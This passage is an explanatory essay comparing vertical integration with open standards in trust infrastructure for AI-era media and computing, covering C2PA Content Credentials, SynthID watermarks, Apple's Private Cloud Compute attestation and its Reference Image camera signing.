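# Vertical integration versus open standards in building trust infrastructure for AI systems

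## What trust infrastructure is and which parts of it can be open or closed

Trust infrastructure is the set of keys, certificates, hardware, logs and rules that lets a stranger check a claim about a computer system or file without taking the claimant's word for it. Web browsers have depended on one since the 1990s, when they began checking websites' certificates. AI has created a need for more of it, because image generators produce pictures that people cannot tell from photographs, and users send private questions to AI models on machines they will never see.

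Some companies build trust infrastructure through vertical integration, in which one company controls the layers of a system, such as the chip, the operating system, the cloud service and the verification. Others use open standards, which are published specifications that anyone may implement and that are maintained by a body with more than one member. Many systems combine the two approaches.

### A photograph of unknown origin

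Suppose a newspaper's picture editor receives a photograph of a flooded street and wants to know whether a camera or an AI model made it. Looking at the picture will probably not be enough to tell, so the editor looks for a record attached to the file. One format for such records is Content Credentials, a signed history of a file's origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, defines the format in an open standard.

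The record contains a hash of the picture, which is a short string of fixed length computed from the file. C2PA's *FAQs* name SHA-256, a hash function that produces 256 bits for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash, and trial and error would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The editor's software recomputes the hash, and if it matches the one in the record, the record belongs to this exact picture. But a forger could alter the picture, compute a new hash and put it in a new record.

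A digital signature deals with that problem. The signer holds two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may have. Signing software combines the private key with the hash of the record:

signature = Sign(private key, H(record))

The editor's software then runs Verify(public key, H(record), signature), which returns true or false. Verifying signatures requires no secret and does not make it easier to forge one.

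The editor still does not know whose public key this is. The editor learns this from a certificate, a short file that binds a public key to a name and is signed by a certificate authority. In the C2PA system, the certificate goes to a product, such as a camera or an editing program, not to the photographer. The verifier must also check the authority's signature, using the authority's own public key, which another authority may vouch for in turn. This chain ends at a trust anchor, a key that the verifier accepts without further proof. The set of anchors that a browser, device or verification tool accepts is its trust list. *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) points out that browsers check websites with the same type of certificate, called X.509, but the coalition keeps its own trust list because it regards vouching for media as a different job from vouching for websites.

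People have to decide which anchors belong on a trust list, because no calculation can determine it, and their decision changes what the editor sees. C2PA's early tools used an interim list, which closed to new entries on 1 January 2026 when an official list replaced it. *Trust lists*, the Content Authenticity Initiative's page for Content Credentials developers, says that verification tools may keep using the old list but must distinguish its signers from those on the new one. A tool that reads only the old list will not recognise a signer who appears only on the new one, even if the signature is sound. The vetting behind an entry also matters. When C2PA launched its conformance programme, which decides which products may obtain certificates, it let participants self-declare that they met the requirements. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) attributes this to the complexity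 of auditing and the wish to start quickly.

Finally, keys leak and devices break, so an authority needs a way to revoke a certificate by giving public notice that nobody should rely on it any longer. Revocation raises the question of whether to trust what the key signed before the notice. A trusted time-stamp, in which an independent service signs the hash together with the time, helps by showing the editor that the signature was made while the certificate was still good. Revocation can also apply to individual devices. In Apple Reference Image, the camera-signing system Apple introduced in September 2026, each sensor has its own key. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that Apple can revoke every image from one sensor if its pictures drift too far from what the hardware should physically produce.

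If every check succeeds, the editor knows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, and that a key belonging to a listed product signed it. The editor still doesn't know whether the street flooded. Someone may have staged the scene, given the picture a false caption, or pointed a genuine camera at a screen. Gregory, who has worked on tools for trustworthy image capture for over a decade, notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for photographs of screens. A signature shows who vouched for the recorded history, but C2PA states explicitly that its credentials carry no judgement about whether that history is true.

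Often the editor will have no record to check, because social media platforms routinely strip the data attached to pictures. The editor can therefore conclude almost nothing from a missing credential, but can still look for a watermark such as Google's SynthID, a signal hidden in the content itself that a matching detector can find. Finding one is strong evidence that AI made or altered the picture. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the picture may come from a generator that adds no watermark, or heavy compression or editing may have damaged the signal, as the EBU (2026), the union of European public broadcasters, warned in a survey of detectors. An editor who finds neither a signature nor a watermark still has to call the photographer.

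Watermarks also differ from signatures in how open they can safely be. Publishing the key that verifies a signature does not weaken security, but access to a watermark detector can help an attacker remove or fake the mark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists limits on how often people may query the detector among the ways to protect the system. A company may keep its detector closed for security, though this also suits a company that wants control.

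### A private question sent to the cloud

The second case concerns a running machine. A woman asks the assistant on her phone what a worrying medical result means, and the question needs a larger model than the phone can hold. Encryption protects her words on the way to the data centre, but not from the computer that answers, because the model has to process the question unencrypted. *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced Apple's cloud system for AI requests, describes what can then go wrong in an ordinary service. A software update may add logging that accidentally captures personal data, or an administrator with emergency access may copy data while fixing a fault. The user has only the provider's promise to protect her data, and outsiders have no general way to test it.

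Part of the remedy is a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a hardware-isolated area that protects code and data from the rest of the machine and from the people who run it, as long as the hardware isn't compromised. (Apple uses the name Secure Enclave more narrowly, for a separate processor that protects cryptographic keys.) The code inside an enclave can still read everything it receives, so the woman needs to know what that code is.

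Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, based on a talk by the engineer Jonathan Mortensen, sets out the exchange:

1. The phone requests evidence about the server.
2. The server returns signed claims about its hardware and software, along with a public key.
3. The phone compares the claims with its own rules about what is acceptable.
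4. If they pass, the phone encrypts the question so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

The claims about software are hashes, called measurements in this setting. The hardware must also tie the public key to the software it has measured. Otherwise a dishonest server operator could present evidence from a trustworthy machine and then have the question sent to a different one. The signature on the evidence leads back to a trust anchor, as the photograph's did. The anchor usually belongs to the maker of the chip or server, so the user has to trust that the maker created the keys properly and kept them secret.

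A measurement is a string of digits, and the operator can connect it with software that somebody has examined by using a transparency log, a public, append-only record that makes secret or altered entries detectable. Such logs commonly use a Merkle tree, in which the log's software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Any change to an old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect the tampering. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry is there. An operator could still try to show different logs to different people, so outsiders need to compare the roots they receive.

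Apple's phones combine the two checks. They send a request only to servers whose measurements match a release in the public log. Apple publishes the software for each release so that researchers can inspect it. To run a version that copied certain users' questions, Apple would have to put that version in the log, where others could find it.

Neither check establishes what the software does. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates this with two versions of a small photo-processing server. The client program accepted a server only if its attestation was valid and its measurement appeared in the log. One version kept nothing after processing each photograph, while the other kept a gradient (the numbers a learning algorithm uses to adjust a model), which took up about 48 kilobytes. Both versions passed the same checks and returned identical files for all 27 photographs.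 The researchers could use the gradient to rebuild the 64-by-64-pixel image from which it was calculated, with an error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ per pixel.

The test ran on a simulation and gives no evidence that Apple keeps any data. It also left out reviewers. The two versions had different measurements, and a reviewer who took the second program apart might have found the extra step. The result is a reason to put little weight on a log that nobody reads. This matters particularly for deletion because no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete data it has received. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) explains that deletion has to happen in software, so users' confidence in it depends on somebody inspecting that software.

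### Five choices behind the word "open"

People who argue about whether such systems should be open often mean different things by "open". A builder can make at least five choices separately: who may read the specification, who may implement it, who can inspect the running code, who decides the trust list, and who may run the verifier. The table shows these choices for five systems. The app store in the last row is the strict kind, where a phone runs only programs that the phone's maker has approved and signed.

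| | Who may read the specification | Who may implement it | Who can inspect the running code | Who decides the trust list | Who may run the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone, in open-source browsers | Browser and operating-system makers | Anyone |
| C2PA | Anyone | Anyone | Varies by product | The coalition | Anyone |
| SynthID (images) | Anyone, in outline | Google and its partners | Google | Google | Google, and OpenAI for its own images |
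| Private Cloud Compute | Anyone | Apple | Anyone, mostly as compiled programs | Apple | Apple devices and researchers |
| App store | Developers, in part | The owner | The owner | The owner | The owner's devices |

C2PA's row looks the most open after that of web certificates, but being free to implement the standard doesn't make a company trusted under it. A camera maker can use the specification without paying licence fees or joining the coalition. To get a certificate that leads back to the official trust list, though, the maker must sign a legal agreement and pass the conformance programme. Without that certificate, the camera's signatures are technically correct, but verifiers treat them as coming from an unknown source. I would not call that a defect, since a list that admitted everybody would be useless. But it does mean that whoever controls the list decides who counts as trustworthy,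 even though the specification is open.

Private Cloud Compute has nearly the opposite profile. Only Apple may operate it or approve its software, but outsiders can download the software of every production release. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for running that software on a Mac, and source code for some components that is available under a limited-use licence. C2PA does not require comparable disclosure from products that implement its standard, so a camera may produce standard Content Credentials from firmware that no outsider has seen. On the third choice, Apple's system is therefore more open than many C2PA products.

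The entries can also change over time, one by one. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public on 7 October 2026, after restricting it to selected testers for more than a year. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reported that the site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, and that users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. The public can now query the verifier but still cannot run a copy of it, and the other four choices did not change. SynthID's openness also varies by medium. The Decoder reported that Google has released the text version as open-source software.

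Vertical integration is a matter of degree too. Private Cloud Compute began on servers that Apple designed around its own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version that runs in Google's data centres on hardware from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. Apple is no longer the sole owner of the hardware layer in that version, but according to Husain and Nguyen, it still controls software approval and the trust list.

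### Why early choices are hard to undo

The economic concepts of network effects, switching costs and lock-in explain why the builders care so much about who goes first. A family's group chat illustrates all three. The messaging app has a network effect because each relative who joins makes it more useful to the others. A daughter who prefers a different app faces switching costs, since she would lose years of messages and have to persuade her grandparents to move. The family is locked in if these switching costs keep them on the app even though most of them would rather use the other one.

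Trust infrastructure has the same properties. Camera makers gain little by signing photographs if no website checks the signatures, and websites gain little by checking if few cameras sign. Once a system has enough of both, its lead tends to grow. Trust anchors also make switching harder, because replacing one means updating every device and program that carries it, while older files still depend on the previous anchor. C2PA had a mild version of this problem when it replaced its interim list and had to keep the old certificates valid for existing content.

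An open standard reduces lock-in but doesn't eliminate it. C2PA lets certificate authorities set their own prices, so a camera maker that dislikes one authority's fees can switch to another. But a maker that objects to the coalition's trust list has no comparable alternative. A trust list can make its maintainer a gatekeeper, meaning a company or body whose permission others need to reach users. (EU law also uses the term for certain large platforms that it formally designates.)

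### Three positions

The people who build and study these systems disagree about who should control them. Supporters of vertical integration want one company to build the whole chain, because protection can fail and responsibility becomes unclear at each handover between suppliers. Apple (2026) argues in *Apple Reference Image* that systems based on C2PA are open to compromise at any point in the editing chain, and that it can do better because it controls both the camera and the cloud. Supporters of a shared open standard answer that no company should decide alone what counts as authentic, least of all for its competitors' products, and that the world's cameras, websites and AI models will never all come from one supplier. A third position combines the two by letting anyone implement the protocols while a few companies with very wide reach enforce the rules, much as browser makers do when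 they refuse certificates from an authority that has misbehaved.

The positions differ on four points. The first is security, where they disagree about which arrangement makes claims harder to forge and gets faults repaired sooner. The second is auditability, the extent to which outsiders can check the system for themselves, where the dispute is whether a company will keep allowing inspection that it could withdraw. The third is lock-in, including what happens to users and developers when the party that controls the trust list changes its terms. The fourth is the pace of adoption. One company can put a feature into all its new phones in a single season, whereas a coalition has to reach agreement first but may then cover devices from many companies.

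## The case for one company building the whole chain

Supporters of vertical integration point out that trust infrastructure usually fails where one supplier hands its work to another and each relies on the other to have finished the job. Attackers look for these gaps and seldom break the mathematics of a digital signature. In 2024 the security firm Binarly described one such case, which it called PKfail. It involved Secure Boot, a feature of personal computers that blocks startup software unless its signature leads back to a key stored in the machine. American Megatrends, which writes startup software for many computer makers, supplied a sample key for testing, labeled "DO NOT TRUST". The makers, including Acer, Dell and Lenovo, should have replaced it with their own keys. Instead, they shipped hundreds of models with a sample key, and the private half of one such key had leaked onto the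 internet. Anyone who had it could get malicious startup software past the check on machines that relied on that key.

A company that made the startup software, the key and the computer would not have had to hand the key to another company. It could still have made the same mistake, because departments in large companies also hand work to each other, and an error there can reach the whole product line. But its engineers would have had the right to inspect both sides of the handover and redesign either one.

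### Changing every layer at once

Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, made the best-known argument about speed in his May 2016 essay "The ecosystem is moving". Signal runs its own servers and does not exchange messages with other services. Critics wanted it to be federated like email, where providers run separate servers that exchange messages using a common protocol. When one critic asked how far the internet would have got without protocols that third parties could implement, Marlinspike replied that such protocols had taken it as far as the late 1990s. He argued that the internet's addressing scheme, the protocol that carries email and the chat protocol XMPP had barely changed since then, while companies that controlled their own networks had kept adding features.

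A change to an open standard takes full effect only after many independent parties adopt it. An engineer who adds encryption to her email program can use it at once, but only with people whose programs also support it, and she has no authority over those programs. Until nearly everyone has switched, her program must keep sending ordinary mail to the rest. XMPP's designers tried to avoid this problem by letting anyone write extensions, but Marlinspike thought this caused fragmentation, because users could not count on their friends' programs supporting the same ones. WhatsApp, by contrast, had just finished encrypting the messages of more than a billion people. The rollout took about a year and a half, starting with text messages on Android in November 2014, but WhatsApp did not have to wait for other messaging services to agree.

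Marlinspike also responded to concerns about giving one company that much power. Users can easily leave a messaging app, because their contacts are in the phone's address book and a new app can find the same people by their numbers. Signal's code is open source, so people who dislike its decisions can run a rival version. Federation may also give users less independence than it seems to, since most of them gather at a few large providers. Someone who runs a private mail server still sends much of their mail to Gmail users, so Google has a copy of those messages.

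Defenders of federation disputed this. Daniel Gultsch, who develops the XMPP app Conversations, objected that XMPP was still evolving. In 2015, Conversations had added end-to-end encryption adapted from Signal's. Matthew Hodgson, a founder of the federated network Matrix, replied in "On Privacy versus Freedom" (2020) that a central service makes every user trust the same operator, whereas a federated network lets people choose an operator or become one. Later events partly supported each side. Matrix's main app turned on encryption by default for private conversations in 2020, four years after WhatsApp finished its own rollout, so a federated network could make the change but took longer. In October 2025, a failure at Amazon's cloud service disrupted Signal for many users at once, which is a risk of having a single operator.

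Marlinspike's argument applies only partly to trust infrastructure. It suits signing, where responding to an attack may require changes to a chip, an operating system and a server in the same month, but it is less suited to verification. Two people chatting need compatible software today, but a court may need to check a photograph in twenty years, perhaps with software from a company that does not exist yet. An unchanged format would then be an advantage. His reassurance about leaving does not apply, because a rival could copy all of a company's signing software and still produce signatures that verifiers reject because the rival's key is not on their trust list.

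### Why an owner might let others in

A company that controls every layer could simply shut everybody else out. In *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (2003), the economist Joseph Farrell and the legal scholar Philip Weiser explained why it often has reason not to. A platform's owner gains when other companies make good complements, which are products that people use together with the platform, such as apps for a phone. Say a buyer values a phone at $1,000, and the maker's own photo-checking app adds $30 to that. An outside developer has a better app that adds $50, and competition keeps its price near zero. The maker can now charge up to $1,050 for the phone, where its own app would have supported only $1,030. In general, if the phone alone is worth V to the buyer, and a competitively priced complement adds v and costs c to supply, then

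highest price of the phone = V + v − c

The owner therefore wants v − c to be as large as possible, no matter who supplies the complement. Farrell and Weiser called this "internalizing complementary efficiencies".

A result that the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838 favours joint ownership more directly. Suppose a camera is useless without a verification service, each has one seller and no costs, and the share of possible buyers who buy is q = 1 − p, where p is the total price. Two separate sellers each charge 1/3, for a total of 2/3, and sell to 1/3 of possible buyers. They price this high because each ignores how raising its own price reduces the other's sales. A single owner would charge 1/2 for both products together and sell to 1/2 of possible buyers. Buyers would pay less, and the owner's profit would be 1/4, against 2/9 for the two sellers combined.

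Farrell and Weiser also listed exceptions, several of which apply to trust infrastructure. An owner may block a complement that could grow into a rival platform, as the US government argued Microsoft had done to Netscape's web browser in the 1990s. If a regulator caps the price of the platform, the owner may favour its own complements to take its profit there. An owner may want to control a complement to charge heavy users more. Some complements are also useful to people who never buy the platform, and the owner collects nothing from those people. An owner can also misjudge its own interests.

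In verified photography, the theory predicts that a phone maker will let many people check signed photographs but restrict who can sign them. Proof is more useful to a photographer when more people can check it, so making checking widely available helps sell phones. A signing service that gave every brand's photographs the same standing would make it easier for customers to switch to a competitor's phone. Apple's behaviour so far fits that prediction, although security would also be a reason to keep signing within one company.

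### How Apple Reference Image works

Apple Reference Image is a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which went on sale on 18 September 2026. It deals with the fact that a digital camera needs software to turn its sensor's measurements into a picture. Each cell on a typical sensor measures light through a filter of one colour. The software then has to work out the missing colours, a step called demosaicing, and correct the shading that the lens causes.

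Nobody can usefully look at a sensor's raw measurements, but a company that waits to sign the finished picture is signing whatever the phone's software produced. Apple notes that, before such a late signature, an attacker could feed false pixels into the connection between sensor and processor or take over the operating system. Its solution is to sign the raw data immediately and turn them into a picture later, somewhere an attacker who controls the phone cannot reach.

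The chain starts at the factory, where each sensor generates its own pair of keys when it first powers up. According to Gregory, the private key never leaves the sensor. Apple certifies the public key, and a factory record shows which sensor and security chip are in the same phone. Without control over production, a company would struggle to tell a key made inside a genuine sensor from one made on a forger's laptop. Independent developers don't have that control. Starling, a Stanford project on authenticating photographs, describes existing tools as either dependent on Apple and Google or hampered by them, because the two companies set the rules for authenticating data on phones.

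To take a reference photograph, the user selects Reference mode before shooting. The sensor restarts in a state where its firmware cannot modify the pixel data, and signs the data straight after capture. Malicious software elsewhere in the phone can still change the data, but any change invalidates the signature. Apple needed a new sensor for this, so it could not give the feature to existing owners through a software update, the way WhatsApp added encryption.

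The phone's Secure Enclave signs some facts about a photograph that originate outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the boundaries of a digital zoom. These facts cannot alter the pixels, though a zoom boundary affects how much of the scene a viewer sees. Apple's servers can later use the factory record to confirm that both signatures came from the same phone.

The time comes from Apple as well, since the owner of a phone can set its clock to anything. The phone regularly fetches a signed time token from an Apple service, every 15 minutes on average, and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs that token together with the pixels, which shows that the capture happened after Apple issued it. The phone then requests a second token to show that the photograph existed by a certain moment. If the tokens carry the times t₁ and t₂, the capture time t lies between them:

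t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂

When a photographer has good reception, the tokens narrow the time of a photograph to a window of minutes. A photographer who has no signal from noon on Monday to noon on Wednesday can still take a valid reference photograph, but the tokens will show only that it was taken sometime in those two days. This step depends less on integration than the others do, because an independent service could issue the tokens if the sensor accepted them.

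The phone now holds what Apple calls a secure digital negative, which carries signatures specific to that device. If the owner chooses to develop it, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute. The servers check the signatures, do only the processing needed to make the picture viewable, and have Apple's signing service sign the result. If the phone's ordinary software developed the negative instead, the original weakness would return, because anyone who had taken over the phone could alter the picture during processing. Apple says that experts can examine the servers' software. Husain and Nguyen's photo server showed that they would have to look for hidden side effects as well as changes to the picture.

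Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, regardless of who took it. Apple chose this partly to protect photographers in war zones, who might be in danger if they had to attach their names to prove a picture genuine. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, wrote that the system can also verify that several images came from the same iPhone. But a reader of his blog pointed out that, according to Apple's text, no outside observer should be able to tell whether two reference images share a device. This protection begins only when the owner develops the negative. Apple warns on its support page, which another reader quoted, that a photograph shared before then may reveal the phone's serial number and the full frame, including anything the zoom had cropped out.

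Finally, Apple can revoke a single photograph or everything from one sensor. Its revocation service keeps a private record linking each photograph's identifier to a sensor. Viewing devices store lists of revoked photographs and check them locally, so nobody else learns which photograph someone is viewing. To revoke a sensor's past photographs without exposing the photographer, Apple needs the cloud's record of who developed what and viewing software that applies the list.

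Even this chain may not belong entirely to one company. MacRumors' *Apple Reportedly Developing Its Own Custom Image Sensor for iPhone* (2025) described Sony as the maker of the sensors in every current iPhone. Two months later, MacRumors' *Apple's Custom Image Sensor Could Debut in 20th Anniversary iPhone* (2025) reported that Apple's first sensor could appear in a phone expected in 2027. Apple calls the sensor in the iPhone 18 Pro "custom-designed", which does not establish who manufactures it. If another company does, the keys that the rest of the chain depends on are created at a supplier.

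Private Cloud Compute's move onto other companies' hardware raises a similar doubt. *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, objects that Apple repeated its old privacy promise after the move. In practice, integration seems to mean that one company sets the rules and holds the signing key, while other companies may still supply parts of the chain.

### What one responsible owner is worth

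Gregory works for WITNESS, a human rights organisation, and helped write the analysis of possible harms that accompanies the C2PA standard. Apple briefed him before the launch. He credits the company with the most reliable method yet of showing that a photograph records what reached the sensor, with separating trust in an image from the identity of the photographer, and with a strong capacity to respond when authentication fails. He also likes that the proof does not depend on collecting location data, which can be inaccurate and can endanger people. His praise deserves some weight because he is so close to the rival standard, but he was assessing a published design and a briefing in the week the phones went on sale, before attackers had had much time to look for weaknesses.

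Supporters of integration argue that when one company builds the whole chain, it is clearly responsible for failures and better able to respond to them. When a false photograph passes every check in a system with many suppliers, the fault may lie with the camera maker, the certificate authority, the editing program or the verifier, and each has a reason to suspect the others first. With Reference Image, Apple is responsible for every such failure. It has the means to repair the fault, including records that can trace the sensor. It also has a strong reason to do so, because its name is on the signature and it sells expensive phones partly on a reputation for security.

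When one company is solely responsible for the whole chain, it also makes the decisions alone. One reader of Schneier's blog described the system as Apple vouching for the image in place of the photographer. Another asked what would stop somebody from having a journalist's phone declared compromised to discredit the evidence on it. Apple's design limits what the company can see, but Apple still has the power to revoke. The record that would show whether a revocation was justified is private, which protects photographers from exposure but also prevents outsiders from reviewing the decision. To be accountable to the public, Apple would need to do more, such as publish its reasons for revocations or allow independent appeals.

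Anonymity has a similar limit. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reported that developers on Hacker News and Reddit objected to how much the guarantee depends on Apple's cloud. The public cannot link two photographs from one phone, but the revocation service can, because revocation requires it. A government that forced Apple to open the service's records could learn which pictures came from the same camera. It would not get the pictures, since the service never has access to them. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) reported, based on a privacy notice in a test version of the software, that Apple receives sensor data, a hash and the results of the assessment, but not the raw photo.

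After developing a photo, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the owner recovers it. Once the negative is erased, nobody can check the sensor's own signature, and the proof depends on Apple's signature alone. Apple designed that signature to stay secure for decades, but an attacker who obtained the signing key could sign pictures that no sensor ever took. Photographers who hadn't kept their negatives would then find it hard to show that a sensor had taken theirs, so a careful newsroom would keep its negatives.

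### Photographs of screens and the private fraud model

A forger can mislead people without breaking any of this. If they display a fake picture on a good screen and photograph it in Reference mode, they get a valid reference image unless Apple's fraud analysis catches it. This meets Apple's promise, which is only that a real sensor took a real photograph at a specific time. The two time tokens can even help the forger. If they photograph a ten-year-old picture of a flood from a screen today, Apple will confirm that the capture happened today.

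Apple also uses an AI model to score whether the raw data have the physical characteristics of its sensors. That should help against data from a fake or tampered sensor. But a photograph of a screen comes from a genuine sensor, so the model would also have to detect signs of the screen. Apple doesn't say in its paper whether it does. Gregory notes that makers of specialist capture apps have run such checks for some time, and Sony's authentication system for news photographers records depth information, which helps to distinguish a real scene from a flat picture of one. Until Apple says more, an editor should assume that a reference image could be a photograph of a screen.

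The weakness matters most where the person holding the phone has a reason to cheat. Developers quoted by InfoQ questioned whether identity verification is a suitable use. When a bank asks for a photograph of a passport, the customer controls the whole scene. Proof that a picture came from a real sensor is much more useful to a newspaper that receives forty pictures of the same street from different people, because it can compare them.

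Apple keeps the workings of the fraud model private. Gregory finds that defensible, because publishing them would help attackers, and the same reasoning applies to watermark detectors. But the secrecy harms photographers whose pictures are wrongly scored as fraudulent. Unlike a signature check, which returns valid or invalid, the model produces a score, and a run of bad scores can lead Apple to revoke everything from a sensor. If five million people used the mode and errors in the model led Apple to revoke one sensor in 10,000, five hundred honest photographers would lose the proof for all their pictures. The true rate may be far lower, but outsiders can't measure it without access to the model.

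### Who can take and check a reference image

The feature began on the main cameras of two phones that start at $1,199 in the United States. At launch, it was unavailable in China because of what Apple (2026) called regulatory requirements, and iPhone 18 Pro owners in the European Union could not capture reference photographs, though people there could develop and view them. Photographers have to choose the mode in advance, so most pictures that bystanders take of sudden events will have no reference image, even when the bystander owns the right phone. Integration let Apple introduce a new sensor, phone software and cloud service in one season, but the hundreds of millions of phones already in use still lack the sensor.

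More devices can check a reference image than can capture one, because any iPhone, iPad or Mac with the 2026 operating systems can display it. Apple also provides programming interfaces that let other companies' apps display these images on those systems, so a news agency could build the check into its own Mac software now. Gregory wrote that Apple promises third-party viewers in the future, probably meaning finished products, since the interfaces came with the new systems. In its announcement, Apple mentions only its own operating systems, not Windows, Android or the web. A checker on those platforms would need Apple's public key and a supported way to read the format and obtain the revocation list.

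Before the launch, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* warned that newsrooms with Content Credentials tools would not be able to validate Apple's photographs automatically. One of Schneier's readers thought that Apple could have done all of this within C2PA and gained interoperability. Currently, a picture editor using a Windows computer who receives a reference image from a reporter has to find a colleague with a Mac or an iPhone to check it.

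## The case for a shared open standard

Supporters of open standards want to solve the problem of the picture editor who needs a colleague's Mac to check a photograph. A news photograph may come from a Nikon camera, pass through Adobe's Photoshop and a newspaper's publishing software, and reach a reader on a Samsung phone through Facebook. If only one company's software can read the proof, it is useless once the picture leaves that company's products. AI-generated pictures also move between companies' products, since people seldom view them only in the program that made them.

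A common format also saves work. Suppose 20 companies make cameras and image generators, and 30 websites want to check pictures. If every company has its own format, the websites have to build 20 × 30 = 600 connections. With a shared format, each company and each website adapts its own products once, for a total of 20 + 30 = 50 adaptations. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study carried out at Microsoft, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) concluded that authentication is unlikely to benefit the public much without interoperable standards. Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in that conclusion, but the saving in work does not depend on the study.

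Supporters also prefer open designs because anyone can look for faults in them. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The proprietary systems that Canon and Nikon cameras used to sign photographs did not meet that requirement. In 2010 and 2011 the Russian software company ElcomSoft broke them and produced doctored pictures that the makers' verification software accepted as originals. Customers had had little chance to judge either design beforehand. ElcomSoft said that Nikon had not responded to its warning.

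The remaining argument for an open standard is that no single company can shut it down. Companies that belong to C2PA have promised to let others use their contributions to the standard for free. If Adobe stopped supporting Content Credentials, other companies could keep making and checking them, whereas nobody could take over Apple Reference Image if Apple dropped it.

Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), adapted from a speech to the European Parliament, argues that large platforms championed openness when they were small, because open internet standards let anyone launch a product. Once dominant, they closed their own systems and made them hard to leave. The essay warns that the same companies are repeating this with AI, and cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed AI models accounted for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open models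 were often cheaper. Developers who build on a closed model depend on its owner's programming interface, and when OpenAI changed the one for GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations.

The revenue figures do not prove lock-in, because customers may have paid more for better models. The pattern over time matters more for trust infrastructure. A company could let everybody check its signatures for free until courts and newspapers relied on them, and then charge for access. An open standard makes that harder if enough companies adopt it early. But the same history is a reason to watch C2PA. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all held seats on its steering committee, and if Brookings is right, their support for openness may not last once the technology is no longer young.

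### How a photograph collects its history

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the coalition's technical specification, sets out how a file's record grows. If a freelance photographer takes a picture of the flooded street with a camera that supports the standard, the camera's software first writes a set of assertions, or statements about the picture. C2PA defines 20 standard assertions and lets companies add their own, but only two are compulsory. One lists actions, here that the camera created the picture. The other, the hard binding, contains a hash of the picture. The camera may add others, such as its model name and a thumbnail.

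The software then puts the hashes of all the assertions into one record, the claim, and signs it. If P₀ is the picture, a₁ to aₙ are the assertions and C₀ is the claim, the steps are:

h₀ = H(P₀), which goes into one of the assertions

C₀ = [H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ)]

s₀ = Sign(camera's private key, C₀)

A forger who alters an assertion changes its hash, so it no longer matches the claim. Altering the claim to fit would invalidate the signature. The assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest, and the camera embeds this in the image file. (The hash of the picture skips the part of the file that holds the manifest, because a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself.)

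An AI image generator follows the same steps with different assertions. C2PA requires the entry for a picture's creation to state the type of source, so a generator that follows the rules labels its pictures as AI-made. The generator can also record the user's prompt as an ingredient, C2PA's term for material that went into a file.

Next, the photographer opens the picture in an editing program, crops it and brightens it. The program checks the camera's manifest and records the result. It then writes a second manifest, which names the original photograph as the parent ingredient, lists both edits, and contains a hash of the new picture, P₁. The program signs this manifest with its own key. The file now holds both manifests, and the newer one is the active manifest.

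The crop has changed the pixels, so the camera's hash, h₀, no longer matches the picture in the file. The camera's signature still shows that the camera signed a picture whose hash was h₀. But a reader has to rely on the editing program's record that P₁ is the same picture, cropped and brightened. Someone with the original file could check this by comparing the two, but the edited file will usually contain only a thumbnail of the original.

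The newspaper's publishing software shrinks the picture for the web and adds a third manifest in the same way. It may sign the manifest with a certificate in the newspaper's name. For this purpose, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a separate list of verified news publishers, including Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

When a reader checks the published picture, the verification tool works backwards:

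1. It finds the active manifest and verifies the signature on the claim.
2. It follows the signer's certificate to an anchor on a trust list, and uses the time-stamp and revocation record to check that the certificate was good when the software signed.
3. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the claim.
4. It hashes the picture and compares the result with the hard binding.
5. It reads the ingredients to show the earlier history, including the results of earlier checks.

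If someone changed a pixel after the newspaper signed the file, the fourth step fails. If the photographer used a program along the way that doesn't support the standard, the history has a gap. C2PA allows such gaps on the grounds that people can still trust a file because they trust the signer of its newest manifest. That may satisfy a reader who trusts the newspaper, but a reader who doesn't can trust the earlier signatures only as much as the programs that made them.

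### Who may sign

C2PA first included an official trust list in version 2.0 of its specification, in January 2024. It maintained the list internally and unofficially for more than a year before handing it to a public conformance programme, which launched quietly in June 2025 at a conference in New York. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compared the programme to the schemes that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. Those schemes mainly show that products work together, whereas C2PA's also has to show that it is hard for an attacker to make a product sign something false.

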